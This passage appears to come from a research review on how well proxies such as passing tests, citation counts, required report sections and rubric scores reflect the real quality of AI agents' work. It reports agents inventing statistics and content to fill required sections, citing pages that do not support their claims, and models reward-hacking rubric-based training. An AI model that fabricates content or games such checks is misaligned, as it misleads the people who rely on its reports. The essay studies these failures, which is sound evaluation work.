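A case with close human supervision had a smaller gap of a different kind. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line compiler under continuous guidance from an engineer at Anthropic. The goal was to pass a well-known suite of over 900 test programs, and the compiler passed them all. On SpecBench, which was not used during development, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of its roughly 50 failures were programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The first suite contains only valid programs, so nobody had checked for this, including the people who supervised the work.

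Evidence from agents that never see any tests also favours unfinished work as the usual explanation. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages in total. The agents saw a description of each stage and some examples, but no tests or test results. GPT-5.5, the best of them, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages, and no agent completed a whole problem without a failure. When the researchers counted only tests of behaviour that the description explicitly mentioned or showed, GPT-5.5 passed at 66.8% of the stages. It had no tests to aim at, but its work still handled the obvious cases and missed many of the others.

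Neither benchmark had people do the same tasks under the same conditions. SpecBench shows that visible tests produce many false passes on agents' work, and that a customer learns little from a perfect visible score on a large program. But programmers who were also free to run the tests until everything passed might have produced just as many false passes.

### Code that the next change has to build on

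Tests check what a program does, not how easily someone can change it later. In METR's study, code quality was a common reason for rejecting patches that passed. SlopCodeBench is designed to measure how easily code can be changed. At each stage, the agent must extend the program it has written so far without seeing the earlier conversation, so a poor design decision at the start makes its later work harder.

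Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. The complexity of a function depends on its number of independent paths (its cyclomatic complexity, which goes up with every "if") and its length:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code).

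Erosion is the mass of all functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. For example, a program might have one function of 100 lines and complexity 20, and ten functions of 25 lines and complexity 4. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. The small ones have a mass of 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 200 in total, so the erosion is 200 / 400 = 0.5.

For comparison, they applied the same measures to 473 maintained Python projects on GitHub, from hobby projects to major frameworks, and followed each one through up to 30 past versions.

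| | Agents' programs | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

A step is one stage for the agents and one sampled version for the human projects. Only 18 of the 473 human projects were as verbose as the average agent program. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth stage, the function had 240 lines and read seven options by hand, each with its own pair of nearly identical branches.

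Agent and human code differ more clearly in their levels than in their trends. Most human projects also became more verbose over time, though far more slowly. The steps are not equivalent, because a stage adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a sampled version of a large framework may barely change the average. The human sample also includes only projects that people have maintained, and people must have abandoned many badly structured programs before anyone could sample them. No human programmers worked through the 36 problems.

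It is also unclear how much the decline matters. Orlanski and colleagues checked whether erosion at one stage predicted test results at the next and found almost no correlation (−0.018). Erosion correlated weakly with higher costs at the next stage (0.167), but program length predicted cost much better (0.502). The problems had at most eight stages, so the study could not detect harm that takes longer to appear. METR's maintainers rejected code for its quality based on what they expected to cause trouble, but nobody followed the code to see whether it did.

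Code quality declined partly because nobody asked the agents to maintain it. The standard instruction told them only to meet the specification and keep track of dependencies. When Orlanski and colleagues added a list of habits to avoid, such as needless checks and very large functions, erosion in the code of three OpenAI models fell by between 34% and 58% and verbosity by roughly 30%. A human professional would have avoided many of these habits without being told. With the list, however, the share of stages at which an agent passed every test dropped by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and in most cases the code still deteriorated from stage to stage.

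### After the merge

If many changes that pass their tests are unsound, a company that relies on agents should see the damage in its own records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company for such damage. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

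The number of merged pull requests was now a public target, a textbook setting for Goodhart's law, but developers did not reach it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Output rose mainly because each developer used the tools for longer, with little change at the date of the announcement.

Quality held up, as far as the company's records show. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of the total. Developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before but only 2.1 times as many new features, which could be a bad sign. But after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature.

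This is the best evidence against a general collapse in the value of passing code. It doesn't contradict METR's results, because pull requests at the company could go through more than one round of review before a merge, whereas METR's agents had one try. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and He and colleagues treat it as close to a best case.

They also warn against reading much into the merge rate, because the review behind it changed. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews with at least one written comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, and approvals without comment stayed at about half. With looser review, the merge rate could hold steady even if the code got worse. Reverts are more informative,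 but they reflect only defects that somebody has noticed, and the growing volume of new work dilutes them. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that harm that appears more slowly remains possible.

Open-source projects also now accept some code with less review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no comment or review from anyone but their author. Developers with little ownership of the code had theirs merged faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged pull requests from each of the five agents it studied faster, on average, than those from people. Pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments than human ones, so faster merging did not always mean less attention. The researchers suggest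 that agents' pull requests may merge faster simply because agents get narrower tasks.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter since early 2024. Throughout that period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but weighting the results by contributor removed the difference. The number of human comments per thousand lines of code fell for both kinds, and for code without signs of AI it dropped to the level of AI code. Reviewers seem to be reading all code less closely, so a merge is now weaker evidence of quality in human work too.

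## Do more citations make an agent's report better supported?

Counting the citations in a report on damp doesn't require reading the sources, whereas a test at least runs the code it checks. When a consultant cited a paper, he had usually found it, looked inside it and decided that it supported his sentence. Each citation was therefore good evidence that he had done all three, but an agent can add a citation after doing only some of them.

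Suppose the report says that extractor fans halved mould in rented flats, and cites a housing survey. The housing charity's director would want to know four things:

- Existence: is there such a survey?
- Relevance: is the survey about damp or mould?
- Support: did the survey find that fans halved mould in rented flats?
- Importance: does it matter to the recommendations whether fans halve mould?

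A program that looks for broken links checks only whether the cited pages exist. Researchers have audited whether the sources cited in agents' reports exist, are relevant and support the claims, but none of these audits measured whether a cited claim matters to the report's conclusions. An agent could therefore do well in all of them by citing sources for accurate sentences that have no bearing on its conclusions.

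### How accurate people's citations were

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which researchers compared claims in medical papers with their cited sources. The studies covered about 32,000 citations, published between 1984 and 2022. About 16.9% of the citations were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%), and 8.0% had major errors, usually meaning the source did not support the claim at all. In one early study, papers made firm statements about Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned it. A typical minor error was a reference to "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

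The error rate has stayed level since the 1980s. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put it higher, at 25.4%, because some studies reported only how many references they had checked. Authors often cite the same reference more than once, so dividing the errors by the number of references makes the rate too high. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, had already found a lower rate by counting each citation separately. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the older studies this way, they got 17.0%.

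Fourteen studies of medical papers found no link between the number of references and the citation error rate, and only two found one. At an error rate of 17%, a paper with 30 citations has about 25 sound ones and a paper with 60 has about 50, so the longer list supports more claims. A minimum number of sources has this effect as long as the error rate doesn't change much as the number of sources grows.

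These papers had passed peer review. Nobody has done the same check on consultants' reports, which may well be worse. Error rates also vary widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas estimate that a new study of the same kind could find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

### Sources that do not exist

People cited non-existent sources long before generative AI, usually through carelessness, according to *GhostCite* (2026). Language models produce them by combining plausible author names, journals and technical terms from a field. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 citations from ten models, found that the models never gave a formal citation unless someone asked for one (0 of 3,030 responses). It concludes that asking for citations induces the fabrication. That is partly true by definition, since a response without citations can't contain a false one, but a contract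 that demands 30 sources does create an occasion for making some up.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten AI systems cited in answers to 100 research questions. Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write a long report with citations, and the other eight were language models that search once and answer. If an address didn't load, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the address as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it had none.

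Between 5% and 18% of each system's addresses didn't load, and between 3% and 13% were hallucinated. Rao and colleagues call the hallucination rates lower bounds, but the rates could be too high because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as hallucinated.

The deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their addresses and the search models 4.8%. But this comparison depends almost entirely on Google's agent, which cited 113 addresses per question, hallucinated 13.3% of them, and supplied nearly three quarters of the addresses in the deep research group. OpenAI's agent cited 41 per question and hallucinated 3.5% of them, a lower rate than that of most of the search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may be restricted to citing pages it has visited, though they couldn't confirm this.

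They also put 2,177 questions written by experts to three newer search models:

| Model | Addresses per question | Share that didn't load |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4 | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3 | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 4.2% |

The model with the fewest citations had the most reliable ones, but GPT-5.1 gave four times as many working links as Gemini 2.5 Pro. If all that mattered were whether the links worked, the director would be right to prefer the longer list despite a few dead links.

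Dead addresses are also easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program that checks whether an address is live, and let the three models use it while answering 435 of the questions. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. (The starting rates differ from those in the table because the program classifies addresses differently.) A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, called the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, in one case for 14 rounds. The program couldn't determine whether 10% to 20% of the addresses were live, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

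The experiment didn't measure whether the replacement pages supported the sentences beside them. Once an agent has such a program, its reports will almost always meet the charity's condition about broken links, so meeting that condition will be very weak evidence that the agent read anything.

The closest comparison of human and machine citations on one measure also concerns whether the cited works exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) tracks how many references in four large collections of papers match no known publication. Typing errors and gaps in the databases left some references unmatched before language models came into use, so the study treats only the rise above that level as evidence of hallucination. The papers are by people who may have used a language model, so the rise is better evidence of their habits than of how agents cite.

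### Relevant sources that do not support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked citations separately for existence, relevance and support. They had agents running on 14 models write reports on questions drawn from a pool of 130, with instructions that set a citation format and a minimum amount of searching. A program then paired each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. A citation passed the existence check if its page loaded. For relevance, a language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and for support, whether the page backed up the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. If a fact was missing from the page, or the judge was uncertain, the sentence failed.

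For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and 81% to 96% of the pages were relevant. The share of sentences that the cited page supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, and was below 60% for nine of the 11. The three open-source models often failed to produce a report with citations. A director who clicked on a few links in one of the commercial models' reports would nearly always find a working page about damp. She would have to look for the particular fact on the page to notice that it was missing.

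Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times two of the models could use their tools, such as web search, before writing. This table shows the share of sentences that the cited page supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
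| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Over the same range, link and relevance scores stayed above 92% for both models, but support fell by an average of about 42 percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6), which the paper reports as 42%. In human work, more searching is normally a good sign.

Most of the drop in GPT-5.4's score came at the two ends of the range, and the score hardly changed between 10 and 100 calls. A report written after two calls can't cite many pages, so the high scores in the first row may rest on few citations. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell less but more steadily, which makes its decline the more convincing of the two. Onweller and colleagues think that the models lose track of which fact came from which page as they collect more material. This fits the results, but agents that search more may also write more specific sentences, which are harder to support.

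The method probably makes the reports look somewhat worse than they are. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including some the agent may not have meant it to cover. The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. If the support judge received the same extract, it would have marked facts further down a long page as unsupported. The researchers checked only 50 to 100 of the support judge's decisions by hand.

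The commercial models' failure rates of 23% to 61% are higher than the 17% in medical papers, but this may not mean that agents cite worse than people, because no study appears to have applied the same measure of support to both. In the medical studies, people checked citations in published articles, whereas Onweller and colleagues had a model check sentences in unreviewed reports. Claude Opus 4.5's 23% isn't far from the human average and is well inside the range that Baethge and Jergas expect from one study to the next, but GPT-5 Mini's 61% is outside that range. At these rates, a report that meets a minimum of 30 citations would have about 23 sound ones if Claude Opus 4.5 wrote it and 12 if GPT-5 Mini did.

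Similarly, Wu and colleagues (2025), as summarized in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), found that 50% to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. None of these figures measures how a writer uses a source. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that when a person had cited a paper to disagree with it, models filling in the same sentence kept the disagreement only 35% to 51% of the time.

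### Where the support gets lost

A consultant usually reads a paper before writing a sentence that cites it. In many deep research systems, one agent searches, another takes notes on the results, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report from those notes. The orchestrator may never see the original page. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citation errors through three such open-source systems, using 20 research questions.

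The study's main measure was citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that have one and whose cited sources support them. Nvidia's AI-Q scored 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%, although they were the top three open-source systems on a leading benchmark for research reports. TrajectoryKit's quality score on that benchmark was competitive with MS-Agent's. In 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors, the content itself was unsupported, and often the orchestrator had attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

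To find where an error began, Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's output with the material it had received. A sentence might say something that the material didn't support. It might also be accurate but rely on uncited material, lose its citation, or cite only some of the sources it needed. If the orchestrator had handled a faulty sentence correctly, they checked the agent that supplied it, and kept going back until they found the mistake or reached the original page.

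In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of all its errors were unsupported content, and the rest were citation mistakes. MS-Agent scored low partly because some of its reports cited the system's internal notes instead of the web pages those notes were based on. A sentence cited this way may be true, but the director can't check it.

Agents made few mistakes when they dealt with one document at a time, and many more when they combined sources. AI-Q's searcher made errors in 3.8% of the passages it copied from single pages, but in 62% of the sentences it wrote when summarizing all the pages a search returned. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages were wrong in 0.9% of cases. However, the systems used different models for different jobs, and Hirsch and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the model from that of the job.

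One experiment tested two fixes for AI-Q on 50 questions. The first gave the orchestrator passages copied from the sources instead of another agent's notes. The second added the instruction "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations". Each raised citation recall by about 5 points, from 64.5% to just under 70%, and left the benchmark's quality score unchanged. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the gain could be partly chance, although testing every version on the same questions should have removed some of the noise. An orchestrator that follows the instruction may also raise recall by leaving out claims it can't support. With either fix, about three in ten sentences that needed support still lacked it.

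The tracing relies on a language model as judge. On a sample of 50 sentences from AI-Q, the model agreed with human annotators 76% of the time.

Another place where support gets lost is revision. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, had five deep research agents write reports and then revise them. Some requests asked for missing content, others for a change of format such as bullet points or a short summary, and others only told the agent to reflect on the report and revise it. The agents usually made more than 90% of the requested edits. Chen and colleagues also measured citation faithfulness, the share of cited claims that their sources support, in four of the agents. (The fifth had no training in citing sources.)

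OpenAI's agent began with a faithfulness of 64% to 80%, depending on the question set. After a request that concerned only the format, its faithfulness fell by 9 to 20 points, while its presentation score stayed the same or rose slightly. The charity could cause such a fall by asking for neater headings. The effect was much smaller for DR Tulu, an open-source agent, whose faithfulness changed by between −6 and +1 points after the same kind of request.

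Perplexity's agent declined the most when told to reflect. Its faithfulness fell by 56 to 67 points, and in 68% of cases the revised report had no citations. A source count would catch the missing citations, so the criterion still has some use as a check against the crudest mistakes. But it wouldn't catch a revised sentence that the cited page no longer supports.

Chen and colleagues had a separate model with a search tool make the revisions. This repaired some of the other damage, but for OpenAI's agent the loss of faithfulness after a request for content grew from 22 to 30 points. Even a report with many accurate citations can consist mostly of uncited claims. In their measurements of first drafts by OpenAI's agent, sources supported 29% to 41% of all claims, well below the figures for cited claims, because many claims had no citation.

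These results suggest that the causal explanation of Goodhart's law is right for citations. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), also summarized in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents and found that whether it attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

### Do readers notice?

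If readers could tell a citation that supports its claim from one that doesn't, the director might catch these failures by reading the report. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this. Visitors to a public website asked questions, saw answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search, and voted for the one they thought was better. The study collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks and estimated how features of an answer affected its chance of winning.

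Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations. An answer one unit ahead on the study's scaled citation count would beat an otherwise equal rival about 55% of the time (coefficient 0.209). For roughly 800 conversations, a language model checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters rewarded both about equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

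Many of the irrelevant citations were near misses, such as a page on a related topic or a claim that went slightly beyond its source, and voters would have had to open the page to notice. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their results are correlations. Systems that retrieve more pages also cite more, and voters may have liked the fuller answers for other reasons. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), which uses data from the same platform, confirms the preference overall but finds no significant effect of citation count when both systems cited news sources. That subset is smaller, so a real effect could be harder to detect.

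Researchers judged differently in *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a similar contest for questions about scientific literature. It collected 20,832 votes, initially from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training. Citation count had a coefficient of only 0.039. Supporting citations helped an answer (0.155), and irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt it about as much (−0.154).

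The scientific contest differed from the other in more than its voters. Both systems worked from the same 30 passages and wrote in plain text, which left less room for an answer to win on appearance. Still, the result suggests that the readers who prefer long reference lists are those who don't know the field or don't check the references, and the charity's director is probably one of them.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the scientific votes, controlling for the answers' length and content and which models wrote them. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, and one with a wider spread of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. In another project, 169 votes by people with PhDs showed the same pattern. Expert readers seem to prefer fewer citations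 from more varied sources, though both effects are small.

A customer without that expertise might have a language model judge the report for her. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four models, none of which could open the sources. All four favoured varied sources more strongly than the researchers had. One standard deviation more variety made an answer 5 to 7.5 points more likely to win, compared with 1.8 points among the researchers. The number of citations made no significant difference to two of the models and counted heavily against an answer for a third. In the tests by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, the best model judge picked the same answer as the researchers 65.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An agent that writes for such a judge can improve its chances by varying its reference list, without opening any of the sources.

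## Does a report with every required section contain the required work?

Suppose an agent delivers the damp report with all five sections the contract requires. The options section compares extractor fans, wall insulation and a heating subsidy, with a price and a yearly saving for each, but the agent never looked up any prices. Nothing on the page shows this, so the housing charity's director ticks off the section along with the other four.

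A consultant could have made up the prices too, but it was usually easier to ring two installers. Methods sections were also usually easier to write after doing the work. A consultant who had interviewed 12 tenants could write from memory how she found them, what she asked and who refused. Without the interviews, she would have had to invent all of this, keep it consistent with the findings, and risk the director asking to speak to a tenant.

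People also discover most of a study's limitations by doing the study. A consultant who writes that she inspected the flats in July, when mould is harder to see, has almost certainly inspected some flats. A language model can write the same sentence without inspecting anything, and inventing a detail takes it no more work than reporting a true one. As with citations, this argument is based on the effort involved, not on measurements.

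### How people check coverage

The director looks only for headings. A checklist adds questions about content, such as whether the report compares at least three options. A rubric is a written list of separately scored criteria, often with weights. The usual score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If the charity's rubric had 20 equally weighted criteria, and one was that the report identifies flats too damp to live in safely, a report that met every criterion except that one would score 95%.

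A long report may need dozens of such judgements, so a language model often makes them. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) examined 139 public code repositories for AI research agents and related tools. A program decided whether to accept a result in 48 of them, a language model in 33, and a combination of the two in 19. The paper classified the other 39 as having no acceptance check, but it had no category for human review.

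A report can have every required section and still fail in three ways. A section may not contain the work its heading describes. Its content may be invented. Or everything in it may be true and on topic but of little use for the reader's decision.

### Empty sections and invented content

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 100 research tasks. Seven experts expanded short questions into detailed requests and wrote three to five checklist items for each, 419 in all. One request, much like the charity's contract, calls for a paper of at least 6,000 words with at least 30 peer-reviewed references and a set list of sections, including methodology and results.

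The agents met between 45% and 72% of the checklist items, so covering a detailed list was not easy for them. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 categories, and the table gives each category's share.

| Stage | Failures |
|---|---|
| Reasoning (28.1%) | Shallow analysis 11.1%, misunderstood request 10.6%, rigid plan 5.6%, narrow scope 0.9% |
| Retrieval (33.1%) | Too little outside information 16.3%, unverified sources 8.7%, inconsistent use of several sources 2.9%, poor match to the reader's needs or the reliability of the evidence 2.9%, poor use of information found 2.3% |
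| Writing (38.8%) | Invented content 19.0%, departure from the expected style or format 10.7%, lack of rigour 4.3%, padding 2.5%, poor structure 2.3% |

Invented content was the largest category, at 19% of failures. Zhang and colleagues don't give the share of reports that contained inventions, but their scores allow a rough estimate. They score each agent at each stage as 100 × cos(*E*/100 × 90°), where *E* is its number of failures over the 100 tasks, so readers can calculate *E* from a score. The 13 entries in their results averaged about two failures per report. If 19% of those were inventions, there were about 37 inventions per 100 reports, some of which may have occurred in the same report.

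The same calculation gives 29 writing failures per 100 reports for Gemini's research agent and 87 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Yet Kimi K2 met slightly more checklist items (67% against 63%). Across all 13 entries, the correlation between checklist items met and writing failures was only about −0.3, so the checklist was a poor guide to which agents invented content, padded their reports or misformatted them.

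A report on power technologies by the agent MiroThinker gives a clear example of an empty section. The request asked for a Monte Carlo simulation, which means running a model many times with randomly varied inputs to see how uncertain the result is. The report mentioned the simulation but gave no input distributions or range of results. Its title also named a framework for analysing business conditions that the report never applied. A reader who knows what a simulation should produce can tell from the report alone that the distributions and results are missing.

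Invented content is harder to catch than an omission because the required item appears to be there. In an essay about investors, Kimi K2 claimed that Duan Yongping's family fund had an audited return of 30.2% a year over two decades, although he is a private investor whose detailed results are generally not public. Perplexity's agent planned an 11-chapter review of corrosion research, couldn't access the databases the plan relied on, and filled the chapters with material it had made up. Zhang and colleagues classed the Perplexity case as rigid planning, which suggests that their invented-content category doesn't cover every invention.

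Some of the requests may have encouraged agents to make things up. One required interviews with five to eight industry experts, which an agent limited to web searches can't conduct. A consultant would phone the client and renegotiate. An agent that must hand in a complete report can either admit that it has no interviews and fail that requirement, or invent them.

Language models did much of the sorting, but the judgements of the model that graded two of the agents agreed well with human experts' judgements (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). All the reports came from AI systems, so the study can't show how often consultants given the same requests would have invented something.

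### Reports that cover the topic and differ in merit

Even when an agent covers a required topic fully and honestly, the customer may learn little from the topic's presence in the report. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses in a total of 36 runs. In 24 of the runs, they asked for special attention to either long-term growth or resilience, and 21 of the resulting reports focused on the requested priority.

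Nearly all of the reports would have passed a checklist item such as "discusses growth" or "discusses resilience". But when the agents ranked the companies on growth, the agent built on an OpenAI model considered risk or predictability and chose Microsoft, while the agent built on an Anthropic model went by the pace of growth and chose Alphabet. Neither agent asked which kind of growth the customer cared about. The Anthropic agent also wrote all 18 of its reports from search results without opening any pages.

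The options section of the damp report could compare the three remedies by price or by how long they last, and either comparison would satisfy the contract. If the charity can't afford to treat the same flat twice, only the second is much use to the director.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this kind of difference in *CompareDR*. They collected 360 reports by nine research systems on 40 tasks and prepared 1,099 criteria, 669 of them about coverage and compliance with the request. A model judge scored coverage one report at a time, but for reasoning it compared two reports on the same task and decided which contributed more. For example, one report on Japan's elderly consumers estimated the size of the market and how uncertain the estimate was, while another described groups of customers and what each might buy. Both covered the task, but a reader might find one far more useful.

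The systems averaged between 70 and 94 points out of 100 on coverage and between 16 and 83 on reasoning. The lower reasoning scores don't mean that the systems are worse at reasoning than at coverage, because reasoning is scored by comparing each report with its rivals, and the average over all nine systems is always 50. The systems rank almost identically on the two measures (the rank correlation, calculated from the published averages, is 0.93). Across whole systems, better coverage therefore still goes with better reasoning, which is evidence that the two are not completely decoupled.

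Coverage is less informative than reasoning about how much better one system is than another. LongCat, a system from the Chinese company Meituan, led Claude Research by 7 points on coverage and by 31 on reasoning. Several members of the CompareDR team work at Meituan, so LongCat's lead needs independent confirmation.

In another test, people planned and checked revisions of 40 of the reports, and a coding agent carried them out. One revision of each report made it better, one made it worse, and one left its quality unchanged. The method that included direct comparisons recognized 32 of the 40 improvements, while a judge that scored each report separately on similar criteria recognized only 6. The comparison method's advantage was smaller for the deteriorations (19 against 14), and it did slightly worse on the revisions that left quality unchanged (26 against 29 of 39). Wu and colleagues used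 these same reports to choose the cut-off for calling two reports equal, so both methods would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

People then chose between reports in 80 pairs. Scores given to one report at a time, mostly for coverage, predicted 62 of the 80 choices. Comparisons alone predicted 66, and the two together predicted 69. A model that read both reports and picked the better one, with no list of criteria, predicted 67, and the difference between 67 and 69 is well within chance. Scoring for coverage therefore helps somewhat in choosing between reports, but a long list of criteria added little to a direct comparison. The charity's director has only one report, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

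### Training on rubric scores

Developers also use rubric scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which puts more pressure on a model to satisfy the rubric than a contract does. Most experiments on this training have used medical or scientific questions rather than long reports, and they measure how it affects aspects of quality that the rubric leaves out.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and graded its answers for coverage and appropriateness. They measured coverage with detailed criteria for each question, similar to those used in training. Practising physicians wrote the appropriateness criteria, which the model had not trained on, such as whether the answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

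After training, the model wrote about four times as much as before. Its reply to the message "My baby has a fever" ran to 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text. But cutting the answers by 42% did not change their appropriateness, so length was not the main cause.

The researchers attribute the fall to how the rubric score adds up. A criterion earns the same credit whether it is hard or easy to meet, so a model can offset a missed decision by adding easy items. To test this, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the change in reward. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. When they gave credit for a group of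 criteria only if the answer met all of them, training recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, which supports their explanation.

An agent trained on the charity's 20-item rubric would face similar incentives. Identifying the unsafe flats might take a week and earn 5% of the score, as much as adding a glossary would.

A language model, not a clinician, scored the answers against the physicians' criteria. To check that the result didn't depend on the rubrics, the researchers also had two model judges choose between the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing any criteria. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

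| Domain of training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Rubric training therefore seems to have made medical answers worse and writing better. The judges disagreed completely about science, but there is some evidence of improvement from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's score rose from 41.1% to 44.7%, and a larger model trained the same way rose from 42.9% to 49.8%. On a medical exam, the smaller model's score fell from 65.2% to 62.6% and the larger one's hardly changed. The result for writing is less certain than the percentages suggest, because model judges tend to favour long answers and certain styles.

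Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a misleading score. The judge may credit a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important. They trained a model on medical and scientific rubrics, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, and had three more advanced models check the results.

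At regular intervals during training, the researchers checked the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit and counted those that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, the share rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%.

In about a third of the undeserved credits, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In another third, the judge inferred something that wasn't in the answer. In the rest, the answer only touched on the right topic or replaced the required idea with a related one. An options section that mentions the cost of insulation without giving a figure might earn credit in any of these ways.

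The strong judge did not solve the problem of omissions. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports a similar trade-off within the rubric itself, where scores on some aspects of quality fell systematically as the total score rose.

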